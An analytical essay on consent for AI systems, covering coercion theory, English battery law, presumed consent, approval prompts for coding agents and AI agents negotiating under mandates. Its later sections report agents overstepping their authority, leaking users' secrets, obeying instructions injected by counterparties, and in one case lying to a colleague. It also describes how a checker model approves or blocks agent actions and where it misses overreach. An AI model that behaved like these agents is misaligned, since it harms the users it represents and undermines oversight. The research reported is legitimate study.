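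Two other accounts deal with the town more directly. Feinberg counts a threat to "fail to prevent" something unwelcome as coercive, provided the coercer has taken control of the person's options. Joan McGregor looks at bargaining power instead. On her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party has nowhere else to go, and the stronger party can influence whether some serious evil happens to them and takes advantage of this. The system meets all these conditions, while a club's customer usually doesn't, since the club has other customers. McGregor's test seems the best of these for the town because it needs neither a history of sabotage nor a complete theory of rights. But it does need an account of "taking advantage", since an honest doctor in a remote village has the same power over her patients without coercing them.

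### Invalid consent and defective consent

Flawed agreement could be void, leaving the other party's duty in place, or it could release them from that duty but leave something to put right. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, calls the second kind of consent defective. In his example, a parent watching a security camera sees their estranged son about to take money from their car. They can't reach him and don't want him to become a thief, so they silently consent. Renzo holds that the son then doesn't violate their right to the money, but may still owe an apology, an explanation or even repayment. The consent is defective because the son wasn't responding to it and would have taken the money anyway.

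Coerced consent is not defective in this sense. Renzo holds that threats invalidate consent because they give the coercer illegitimate control over the victim's deliberation. A hard choice alone doesn't invalidate consent. If the attempted theft led to an accident, and the parent had to let the son amputate a finger to save the hand, the consent would be valid. Although the son would have caused the emergency, he wouldn't have created the choice in order to control the parent.

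By this standard, the town's consent would be invalid if the system had encouraged dependence to get its way, and might be valid if the dependence had arisen innocently. This test is difficult to apply to an AI system whose intentions nobody can inspect. Dougherty also describes someone who knows he will lose his temper and smash the victim's glasses if refused, and who honestly warns the victim out of concern. The resulting consent is still invalid, despite his good intentions.

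The idea of defective consent is more useful for the surgeon who operates whether or not patients agree, and whose patient happens to have agreed. On Renzo's view, the patient has released the surgeon from a duty, but something is still wrong because the patient's decision didn't guide what the surgeon did. A specification for AI systems should be stricter and treat crossing a boundary in this way as a violation. Otherwise, a system could make resistance look hopeless and rely on people to consent to what they couldn't prevent.

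Deception raises a similar question. In studies published in the *Yale Law Journal*, Sommers found that people tend to regard agreement obtained by deception as consent, including in scenarios about sex and surgery. A system that learned the rules of consent from popular judgments might therefore learn to tolerate lies that medical ethics forbids.

### Agreements made under injustice

People in the town can still consent to some things. If a resident needs an operation that only the system can perform, treating her agreement as void because she depends on the system would leave her without treatment.

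*Normative Uncertainty, Normative Powers, and Limits on Freedom of Contract* (Stone, 2020) offers a way to distinguish the operation from the implants. Stone points out that unjust distribution of wealth probably affects every transaction at least slightly, so invalidating all affected agreements would leave hardly any valid. She argues that people make agreements because they are uncertain what justice requires of them, and that an agreement binds them only if it is a reasonable answer to that question. A transparently exploitative contract therefore fails even if both sides entered it freely, while a contract that gives a poorer party generous terms may be valid even if that party would never have signed it in a just society.

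Stone's example is a natural disaster in which too few people fulfill their duty to help. Someone who has already done their share then sells necessities at exorbitant prices. Stone thinks these agreements might be invalid because the seller is profiting from other people's failure to help. The implants look similar, since residents would accept them only because they have nowhere else to turn. An operation on ordinary terms is different because it doesn't exploit anyone's dependence.

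Stone's account still needs some view of justice, though only enough to recognise obvious exploitation. It also implies that a patient's consent has no role when an operation is certain to be in the patient's interests, which a boundary specification should reject. Stone replies that such certainty is rare and that a surgeon who didn't ask would be acting recklessly, but an AI system might often believe it was certain.

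### What a specification would have to measure

To detect coercion, a specification would need information on what alternatives the person had, how much they would lose by refusing, and who caused that situation, since none of these is enough alone.

| Case | Alternatives | Cost of refusing | Who caused it | Is the consent valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with an aggressive tumour agrees to surgery | None that work | Death | Nobody | Yes |
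| Poisoned man accepts an antidote from a stranger | None | Death | The poisoner | Yes |
| Farmer accepts the implant after the company poisons her well | A ruined farm | 4 | The company | No |
| Ruth agrees to surgery to keep her scans | Perhaps another hospital | Her monitoring | The hospital's system | No |
| Town accepts the implants | Life without the system | 4 | Partly the system | Disputed |

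The tumour patient has the most to lose by refusing, yet surgery like hers is the standard example of a welcome boundary crossing. The poisoned man's case shows why it matters who caused the pressure. If any wrongful pressure invalidated consent, crime victims could not validly consent to being helped. Kiener argues in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion* that validity in such cases depends on how the recipient of the consent behaves, not on the third party's coercion by itself. A stranger who provides the antidote is helping the man, unless the stranger arranged the poisoning in order to sell it.

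Causation is the hardest of the three to measure, especially when dependence has built up over twenty years. A designer could avoid some of the difficulty with a narrower rule that forbids an AI system from making basic supplies conditional on consent to a boundary crossing, unless providing the supply requires that crossing. A doctor's system could still insist on a blood test before prescribing a drug that might be dangerous without one. The town's system could raise its prices, but it couldn't demand implants in return for water. This rule needs a list of basic supplies, which Davidad's constructive goals partly provide. It wouldn't stop the system from leaving, so the specification would also have to require the system to keep supplies running until people had a workable replacement.

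Auditors could check the rule by comparing what happens to people who refuse and people who agree. This would catch a system that punished refusals without making a threat, but it wouldn't work if everyone was too frightened to refuse. Dougherty points out that most writing on coerced consent assumes people know what will happen if they say no. A resident who thinks refusing carries a 10 per cent chance of losing a service worth 13 to her faces an expected loss of 1.3, even if the system would never cut her off. She needs good evidence that her water will keep running before the system asks her about the implant.

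## Implied, presumed and standing consent for routine actions

Maya's permission for the pharmacy robot needed seven fields to cover one delivery. Suppose she also has an AI assistant that reads her email, orders her groceries and books her appointments. It might take 400 small actions a day that affect her or her belongings. If it asked her about each one, and each question took five seconds, she would spend more than half an hour a day answering. Evidence from AI agents suggests she would soon stop reading the questions.

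Most of this evidence comes from coding agents, which ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. That figure proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably safe. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one prompt partway through each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

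The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an owner would, and Anthropic was promoting a product that replaces prompts. The decline is harder to dismiss, although people who click without reading also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for some of it.

Even reading an approval prompt carefully may not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* argues that effective oversight requires access to the relevant facts as well as the power to intervene. The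 setup-script prompt lets the user stop the script without giving her the facts she needs to decide whether to do so.

### Three alternatives to asking each time

Consent is implied when someone's conduct or the context expresses it without words, as when a patient holds out her arm for a blood-pressure cuff. Presumed consent comes from a rule that people count as agreeing unless they object. Standing consent is a single permission given in advance for many later actions. The care-home resident could tell the robot once that it may change his dressings while he sleeps, so it would not have to wake him 1,000 times to ask.

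| Kind | Example | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Implied | A patient holds out her arm for the cuff | She pulls away, or she thought the nurse wanted to look at a rash |
| Presumed | The law treats adults as organ donors unless they opt out | The person objects, never heard of the rule, or had no practical way to object |
| Standing | A resident allows dressing changes while he sleeps | He withdraws it, its term ends, or the wound now needs a different treatment |

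Implied and standing consent both depend on something the person did. Presumed consent is a weaker kind of waiver because it may cover someone who has never thought about the matter and, unlike hypothetical consent, involves no prediction about that individual. Bolinger's conditions for a sign of consent suggest that silence might be enough only if people know it counts as agreement and can easily say no. A company that hides the relevant setting four menus deep doesn't meet either condition.

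### Everyday contact and emergencies in English law

Under English law, the slightest unlawful touch can be a battery, so judges have had to explain why ordinary jostling in a crowded supermarket isn't one. In *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), Robert Goff considered two explanations. One was that people who go out in public impliedly consent to some jostling. The other was a general exception for contact that is acceptable in the ordinary conduct of daily life.

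Goff, by then Lord Goff, returned to the question in *Re F* (House of Lords, 1989). He called the first explanation artificial, because it is difficult to attribute consent to young children or to people whose mental disorder prevents them from consenting. He therefore preferred the general exception.

Goff's exception is useful for a boundary specification because it keeps a widely drawn boundary from making daily life depend on implied consent. A delivery robot that brushes against someone's coat in a crowd doesn't need to establish that the person agreed to this by going out. The exception resembles Davidad's view that ordinary influences don't cross a boundary, but Goff asked whether contact was acceptable, whereas Davidad's test depends on whether a model of ordinary life predicts its effects. Pickpocketing, for example, could become entirely predictable and still fall outside Goff's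 exception because it isn't acceptable.

He also made finer distinctions than a test that treats touch like sound. A person may tap a stranger's arm to get their attention but may not hold them back, and repeated tapping can become unlawful if the stranger obviously ignores it. Designers can't simply copy these distinctions, because people may not accept the same touching from a robot as from another person.

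Someone who knows that a person has refused contact can't rely on implied consent, even if they mean well. Mrs Justice Steyn (2023), in *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions*, considered the case of a man who found his partner drunk on a dark road. He grabbed her shoulders to take her to his car, knowing she didn't want to go, and she fell when he let go. His lawyer argued that implied consent covered this, but Steyn upheld the conviction. She accepted that someone might lawfully stop a person from jumping off a high building, but thought the rescuer would more likely rely on a defence other than implied consent.

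Medical treatment falls outside the everyday exception, even for minor ailments. Goff justified treating an unconscious patient by a separate principle of necessity, which has two requirements:

- Someone must need to act when it isn't practicable to communicate with the patient.
- The action must be what a reasonable person would do in the patient's best interests.

A surgeon may therefore amputate an unconscious passenger's limb to free him from a wrecked train. But necessity does not justify acting if a more suitable person is available and willing to help, or if the action goes against the patient's known wishes, so far as he could form them rationally. If the patient will soon wake up, the surgeon should do no more than is reasonably required before then.

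Necessity seems a better basis for emergency action by an AI system than hypothetical consent. A robot that has never met an injured passenger can't predict much about what he would agree to, but it can often tell that he is bleeding and can't answer. Necessity also applies less often as communication improves. Goff noted that it once allowed the master of a ship far from home to act for an owner he couldn't reach, and that modern communications have overcome this difficulty. An AI agent that can phone its user will seldom be able to claim necessity on that ground.

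Goff left open when a surgeon who discovers a second condition during an operation may treat it immediately and when he must wait for the patient to wake up. AI agents will often discover things partway through a task, so a permission should state in advance how they may respond.

### What happens when countries presume consent

Organ donation is a large practical test of presumed consent. Registration rates are on average about six times as high in countries with an opt-out system as in countries where donors must sign up. Opt-out systems count silence as registration, so higher rates are expected, and actual donations are a better test.

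Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in.

| Donors | Average annual change after switching, per million people | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceased | +1.21 (7%) | No |
| Living | −4.59 (29%) | Yes |

Surveys and experiments suggest that living donations fell because people under an opt-out system are more likely to think there are already enough organs.

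Another study, summarised in Max Planck Society's *Organ donation*, found that switching to opt-out didn't increase deceased donations in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay or Wales. But Güntürkün and colleagues estimate gains of about 5 deceased donors per million in Argentina and Wales. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* calls the evidence mixed, because some studies associate opt-out systems with higher transplant rates. Consent law alone doesn't determine donation rates. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* notes that Spain's legal framework is similar to England's, yet Spain's donation rate was 46.7 per million in 2022. England's was about 21 per million in 2025.

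Relatives in England can still prevent a donation under the country's opt-out law. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, report that fewer than half of families agree when the law merely presumes the dead person's consent, perhaps because few people treat silence as a real decision. Among all families approached by nurses, agreement fell from 69 per cent in 2020, when England adopted the opt-out system, to 57 per cent in 2025. An official evaluation concluded that the new law probably didn't cause the fall, and public opinion of the health service worsened over the same period.

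The Netherlands also switched in 2020, but it recorded an entry for every adult. In January 2026 the Dutch register showed a refusal for 31 per cent of people, and the English register for 4 per cent. The two countries differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that many people in England object but have never said so.

An AI company that presumed consent unless users changed a setting could similarly expect to record nearly everyone as consenting while learning little about what they want. It would probably also lack a safeguard like the nurse who talks to the family before anyone removes an organ.

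### Consent signals for websites

Under EU data protection law, consent is much harder to infer from silence. It must be specific, informed and unambiguous, which is why websites show so many cookie banners. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people state their choice once, in a machine-readable signal that their browser would send to every site.

Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem*, argues that such signals already work. Since 2020, the Global Privacy Control signal has let people refuse the sale or sharing of their data. Twelve US states require companies to honour it, and California will require every browser to offer an opt-out signal by January 2027. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) also supported the Commission's proposal. According to Kollnig, European governments feared that the proposal would reduce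 advertising revenue for news and media companies.

In a joint statement with other business groups, the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026) also objected that a browser signal may be able to express "no" across all websites but can hardly express a valid "yes" to any particular one. The point seems right, even though businesses have an interest in making refusal less convenient. "Don't share my data with anyone" is a clear instruction, while "share my data with anyone who asks" isn't informed consent to any particular use of it. A boundary specification could likewise let people make standing refusals as broad as they like but keep standing permissions narrow.

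The browser signal may not become law. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed a negotiating position that removes it, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position. Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?* reported in August that MEPs had tabled 1,840 amendments and that the lead negotiators wanted committees to vote before February 2027.

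The Council would instead reduce the number of banners by widening the exceptions to consent, for example to cover cookies that keep a device secure. Like Goff's exception for everyday contact, this avoids pretending that people have agreed to something trivial. But according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the same text would also presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. Companies could then train AI systems on people's old chats without consent, although people could object in specific cases. This doesn't seem comparable to everyday contact such as being jostled in a supermarket.

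### How automatic approval works

Developers of coding agents have responded to unread prompts by letting software approve most actions. Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many of its users in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do narrow types of action that the user has already allowed.
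2. Edits inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. A separate AI model checks everything else, including commands that could delete data or send it elsewhere.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, if a user says "clean up old branches", the checker should stop the agent from deleting copies on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the local ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

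In effect, the checker infers implied consent from the user's instructions. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user's consent covered the action.

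This may explain why tests of auto mode give such different results. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89 per cent of the clearly dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81 per cent miss rate in a test of 128 ambiguous scenarios. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

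Users could instead write their own standing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who were not software professionals. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

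The standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the third group stopped a smaller share of the unrequested actions. Its share was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points lower than the automated reviewer's. People in the third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed their decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when prompted. Yan's experiment can't show why they approved so many, because the three designs differed in several ways.

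Individual approval did at least as well as automated review in Yan's study and far worse in Anthropic's. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, which described everyday actions in plain language, while Anthropic's testers could see more than 50 prompts to run computer commands. People may judge approval prompts reasonably well when the prompts are few and easy to understand.

Another option is to learn from a user's past decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a predictor that was right in 94.4 per cent of its high-confidence predictions. Its accuracy was 66.9 per cent when it had no record of the user's earlier choices. But a predictor trained on the clicks of tired users would learn when they click "yes", which may not be when they agree. For the same reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews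 with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

### A rule for asking

The care robot compared the expected loss from acting without permission with the cost of waking the resident. An assistant can make the same comparison in money. If p is the chance that the person would object to an action, H is the harm if they do, and c is the cost of interrupting them, the assistant should ask when

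p × H > c.

Suppose that p is 0.1 per cent and an interruption costs 10 cents.

| Harm if the person objects | Expected harm | Should the assistant ask? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.5 cents | No |
| $100 | 10 cents | Break-even |
| $10,000 | $10 | Yes |

This assumes that people always refuse what they don't want. If they catch only a fraction d of unwanted actions, asking is worthwhile when

p × H × d > c.

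The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent later. At those rates, the break-even harm rises from $100 to about $590 and then to $2,000. Unnecessary questions therefore cost more than 10 cents each, because they make people less likely to notice the question about $10,000.

Small risks also add up. If an assistant takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being unwanted, the chance of at least one unwanted effect is

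1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The assistant is still right not to ask, judged by total costs. If each mistake does $5 of harm, the expected harm from all 1,000 actions is $5, while asking about them all would cost $100. But if the assistant takes 1,000 such actions every day, its user should expect about one unwanted effect a day, and a company with a million such users would cause about a million a day.

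Mistakes often aren't independent. Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that Maya is happy for it to share her calendar. If this is the only source of error, there is just a 0.1 per cent chance that anything goes wrong, but if it does, all 1,000 actions are unwanted. A single question would prevent all of them. For n actions that depend on the same belief, the assistant should ask once when

n × p × H > c.

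If each action does $5 of harm, asking one question is worthwhile once the assistant expects to take more than 20 such actions. This is a good argument for standing consent, because asking about a type of action can be worthwhile even when no single action of that type would justify a question. Adding up related actions also stops an assistant from avoiding a question by dividing a $10,000 harm into 2,000 harms of $5.

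### Should consent have a price?

Suppose the assistant secretly reads Maya's diary to choose a birthday present for her. She likes the present and never finds out. The expected harm is close to zero, so by the rule the assistant had no reason to ask, yet most people would say it wronged her. Nozick's objection to letting people cross boundaries and pay compensation applies here too, and Maya doesn't even get compensation.

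A designer could include the wrong itself in H, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give it. The company that makes the assistant would have a reason to set H low and c high, especially if it counted its own lost sales as part of the cost of interrupting people.

Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody insists on consent for everything, and cite the law on everyday contact. But Goff's exception for everyday contact depends on the type of contact. It lets a shopper brush past strangers but not search their pockets, however unlikely they are to notice or mind.

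The rule is much easier to defend if it applies only within a standing permission. Maya might let the assistant reorder household goods, and might also tell it how much she dislikes interruptions. The assistant could then use the rule to decide which orders to check with her. She has already accepted the risk that it will buy the wrong soap. But she hasn't given it any permission involving her diary, so a low expected harm wouldn't entitle the assistant to read it.

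### Limits, undo and expiry

A standing permission needs more safeguards than a single one, because the person usually isn't watching when the assistant uses it. Maya's might look like this:

| Type of action | What the assistant may do without asking | Can she undo it? | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing email | Anything except permanent deletion | Yes | After a year |
| Reordering household goods | Spend up to $40 an order and $150 a month | Usually, by returning them | After three months |
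| Sending messages in her name | Confirm appointments she has made | Only partly, with a correction | After three months |
| Sharing medical records | Nothing | No | After each disclosure she approves |

Limits by type answer the objection about pricing most directly, because the assistant couldn't share Maya's medical records without asking, however low it estimated the harm to be. Anthropic's auto mode has a similar category of "hard denies", which are actions the checker should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Yan's results suggest that many people won't set firm limits for themselves, so designers may have to propose some. But if users never look at the proposed limits, the designers are still presuming consent.

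Being able to undo actions makes mistakes less harmful, and Salerno and colleagues recommend showing people clearly which actions they can reverse. Undo works well for email and computer code, but it can't make a disclosed medical record private again or heal an incision without a scar. It also helps only if Maya notices the mistake, so the assistant should send her a short weekly list of what it has done.

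Expiry protects people whose circumstances or wishes have changed. When a permission expires, the assistant could show Maya how it used the permission and ask whether to renew it. People seem to take broader questions like this more seriously. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposed but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, though some may have rejected a plan just because they thought it was bad. If Maya doesn't answer, the permission should lapse, because renewing it automatically would treat her silence as consent.

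Refusals, by contrast, should last until Maya changes her mind. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If Maya tells the pharmacy's robot not to come through the gate, it shouldn't try to get in over the back fence.

The assistant also shouldn't keep asking after a refusal. According to the consent-software company Usercentrics, both EU proposals would stop a website from repeating a refused request for the same purpose for a set period, six months in the Commission's version and at least four in the Council's. If Maya's assistant could ask for her medical records again every morning, her agreement in the sixth week would be poor evidence that she wanted to share them.

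## Whether an AI agent may consent on a person's behalf

Maya's assistant can reorder soap without asking because she gave it standing permission. But other people and their AI agents will also ask the assistant to agree to things for her. Suppose the pharmacy's system offers $5 off each prescription if its robot may film her garden. Maya is at work, the offer ends at noon, and the assistant is fairly sure she would accept. If it says yes, the pharmacy will have a record of consent that is accurate except that Maya didn't make the decision.

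### Carrying out, choosing and accepting

An assistant can do three quite different things that all look like agreeing on Maya's behalf.

| What the assistant does | Example | What Maya has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out a decision | Tells the pharmacy that the robot may come at 4 p.m., as she asked | Everything that matters |
| Chooses within a mandate | Picks any delivery slot on a weekday afternoon | The limits, but not the slot |
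| Decides what she accepts | Lets the robot film in return for the discount | Nothing about filming |

When an assistant passes on Maya's answer, the consent is hers, and the main risk is that the message gets garbled, as it did when Ken told Jim he wasn't welcome at Jane's party. When the assistant picks a slot, it makes a choice, but Maya has already consented to every slot it could pick. When it accepts the filming, only the assistant has consented.

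Vague instructions blur these differences. If Maya had said "get me a good deal from the pharmacy", the assistant might have read that as covering the filming. Users of coding agents seem to keep most of the larger decisions, but not all. Anthropic used an AI classifier to attribute decisions in Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

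### Authority and duties in agency law

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as brokers and lawyers. The person they act for is the principal, and the authority the principal gives them is often called a mandate.

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. It has apparent authority to do what an outsider reasonably believes it may do, if that belief comes from something the principal has said or done. An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. Suppose Maya tells the pharmacy that her assistant handles her orders, then privately limits the assistant to $40 an order. If the assistant spends $60, it exceeds its actual authority, but the pharmacy can probably still make Maya pay, because it relied on what she said and had no way to know about the limit.

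Apparent authority is a sensible basis for deciding who bears a financial loss, since Maya could have told the pharmacy about the limit, but it is a poor reason to operate on someone. If the assistant wrongly told a clinic that she had agreed to a procedure, the clinic might reasonably believe it and still wrong her by operating, just as Bolinger's doctor wronged his patient by relying on a false consent form he reasonably believed. A boundary specification could use apparent authority to settle who pays for a mistake, while counting any crossing without actual authority as a violation.

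Agents also owe duties to their principals. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, took five of them from the American Law Institute's restatement of US agency law and turned them into tests for AI agents that negotiate on behalf of a user.

| Duty | What it requires | How the test detects a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Put the user's interests first | The agent accepts terms worse than the user's current limit |
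| Obedience | Stay within actual authority | It agrees, or shares a protected document, without a required approval |
| Confidentiality | Keep the user's secrets | It reveals a sensitive fact, a weak bargaining position or the user's limit |
| Candour | Be truthful | It asks the user to approve an amount that nobody has offered |
| Diligence | Pursue the available remedies | It gives up when a company stonewalls, instead of escalating |

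The duties apply to software only by analogy, because courts can't hold a program liable. A developer could still owe them to the user, and a specification could require them. Only obedience bears directly on whether the user consented, but the other duties affect whether it was reasonable to let the agent choose.

### Testing agents against a mandate

Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 1,764 scenarios about matters such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. Each of 252 situations appears seven times, with the other side using a different tactic each time. The user's mandate to the agent has two thresholds. For example, a user might let the agent accept any refund of at least $200, tell it to ask about offers between $145 and $200, and forbid it to take less than $145. A simulated user answers when the agent asks, and the other side follows a fixed script that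 responds to what the agent does and reveals.

An agent succeeds only if it reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. The right outcome is an agreement within the mandate if one is possible, and no agreement otherwise. Liu tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of the scenarios, and their success rates ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92 per cent of the scenarios, so most of them could be solved, though Liu wrote the program with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked.

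Across all the models, 48 per cent of the agreements broke at least one of the three duties. Many of these failures were leaks, so that figure is not the share of agreements that users had not authorised. With 16 of the 17 models, agents revealed the user's limit more often than they broke it. In one negotiation, an internet provider offered a credit of $140. The agent, which ran on the most successful model, asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to the regulator unless they could agree on at least $145. The provider then paid exactly $145.

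Failures to obey matter more for consent, and they occurred in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. Agents also sometimes followed instructions that the other side had put in its messages. When they did, their agreement expressed the other side's wishes rather than those of the person they represented.

The fixed script lets Liu attribute differences in the results to the agents, and measure exactly how much a user loses from a leak. But the script exploits every leak, which real negotiators often fail to do. The scenarios and users were artificial, Liu switched off extended reasoning in the models that offered it, and the test didn't include the leading commercial models. The results are good evidence that an agent can close deals and still be a bad representative, but they don't show how often the best current agents fail.

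Liu also tried some remedies on one model. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. Ordinary code that blocked unapproved binding steps removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but it couldn't stop leaks because it didn't read the messages. This is encouraging for a boundary specification, since a designer can enforce the consent part of the mandate without relying on the model to behave well.

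### What people notice about their agents

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price, then negotiated for them with a budget of $100. Nobody approved individual deals or spoke to their agent during the bargaining. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

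Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In two of these versions, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

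People hardly noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that the choice of model affected prices. It is weaker evidence about satisfaction, because only 52 people finished the survey, all of them volunteers, and they rated the deals before exchanging any goods. They may also have considered both sides when rating fairness, so the ratings don't directly measure how well they thought their own agent had done. Anthropic didn't check systematically whether agents had kept to their mandates. One agent, arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, said it had been busy moving house. Another bought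 its user a snowboard he already owned. That purchase suited his tastes and may have been within his instructions, but he probably wouldn't have made it himself.

A follow-up experiment shows why such mistakes are hard to avoid. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. Each person also ranked ten books, and their agent ranked the same ten. The agents put 61 per cent of pairs in the same order as their users did. Guessing would match about half, though Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short chat.

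The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they didn't know enough about the people they represented. That lack of knowledge seems more troubling for consent than Haiku's bad prices, because a better negotiator would have sold the bike for more but still wouldn't have known whether Maya minds a camera in her garden.

### What people lose by keeping control

The best evidence for letting agents decide comes from Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, who had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three. The players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model:

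- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players could also ignore the AI and act for themselves on any turn. When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44 per cent chose the adviser and 19 per cent the delegate. But only access to the delegate seemed to make groups better off. Groups without AI achieved about 54 per cent of the greatest possible gain from trade, and access to a delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points. Access to an adviser raised it by 0.6 points and access to a coach by 2.6, but neither increase was statistically significant.

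The delegate's advantage is uncertain. It was statistically significant before Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.033), but not after (p = 0.10). The groups without AI came from an earlier study. Players also had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond, which left less time to consider the adviser's suggestions or the coach's comments.

Zhu and colleagues think people lost the gains by filtering the AI's proposals. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29 per cent of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 30.5 per cent of those who asked the coach for feedback changed their offer. People also tended to favour even swaps, which left them with fewer chips in a short game but might build trust between colleagues who will bargain again.

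The game can show that human approval sometimes makes results worse on a known measure. It isn't evidence that people should let agents decide what to accept on their behalf, because the experimenters had set the value of every chip and nobody had to work out what a player valued. In the book swap, the agents did have to work this out, and they did only slightly better than a coin flip.

### Satisfaction and sign-off

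Someone deciding how much freedom to give an agent can't rely on users' satisfaction, because users may not notice a bad deal, or assume that approving every step makes things better. In Liu's results, 29 per cent of the agreements that broke a duty still gave the user better terms than their limit. A user who saw only the price would have no reason to complain that the agent had skipped a required approval or revealed a medical diagnosis.

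Worse terms don't always mean the agent has failed. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on how people trade the quality of decisions against the effort they save. Maya might happily lose $2 on a bicycle to avoid an evening of haggling. But she needs to know she is making this trade, and the people Haiku represented didn't know they were making it.

Approving every step takes a lot of time, even for people who work with agents all day. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 per cent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input.

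Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window as a compromise. The agent would show the user a proposed trade and its reasons, wait, and then go ahead unless the user objected. This suits small purchases, though a user who felt obliged to check every proposal would save little effort. For anything important, it has the usual fault of presumed consent, because the agent would treat a user who was asleep as having agreed.

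An auditor could also check a random sample of the agent's agreements against the mandate afterwards, looking for missing approvals, which are easier to detect than a poor price. If an agent exceeded its authority in 10 per cent of its agreements, a sample of 20 would include at least one violation about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Checking 20 agreements out of several hundred takes little time, and the result doesn't depend on whether the user is happy. An audit only detects violations that have already happened, so it works best for reversible agreements.

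### Chains of agents and changed mandates

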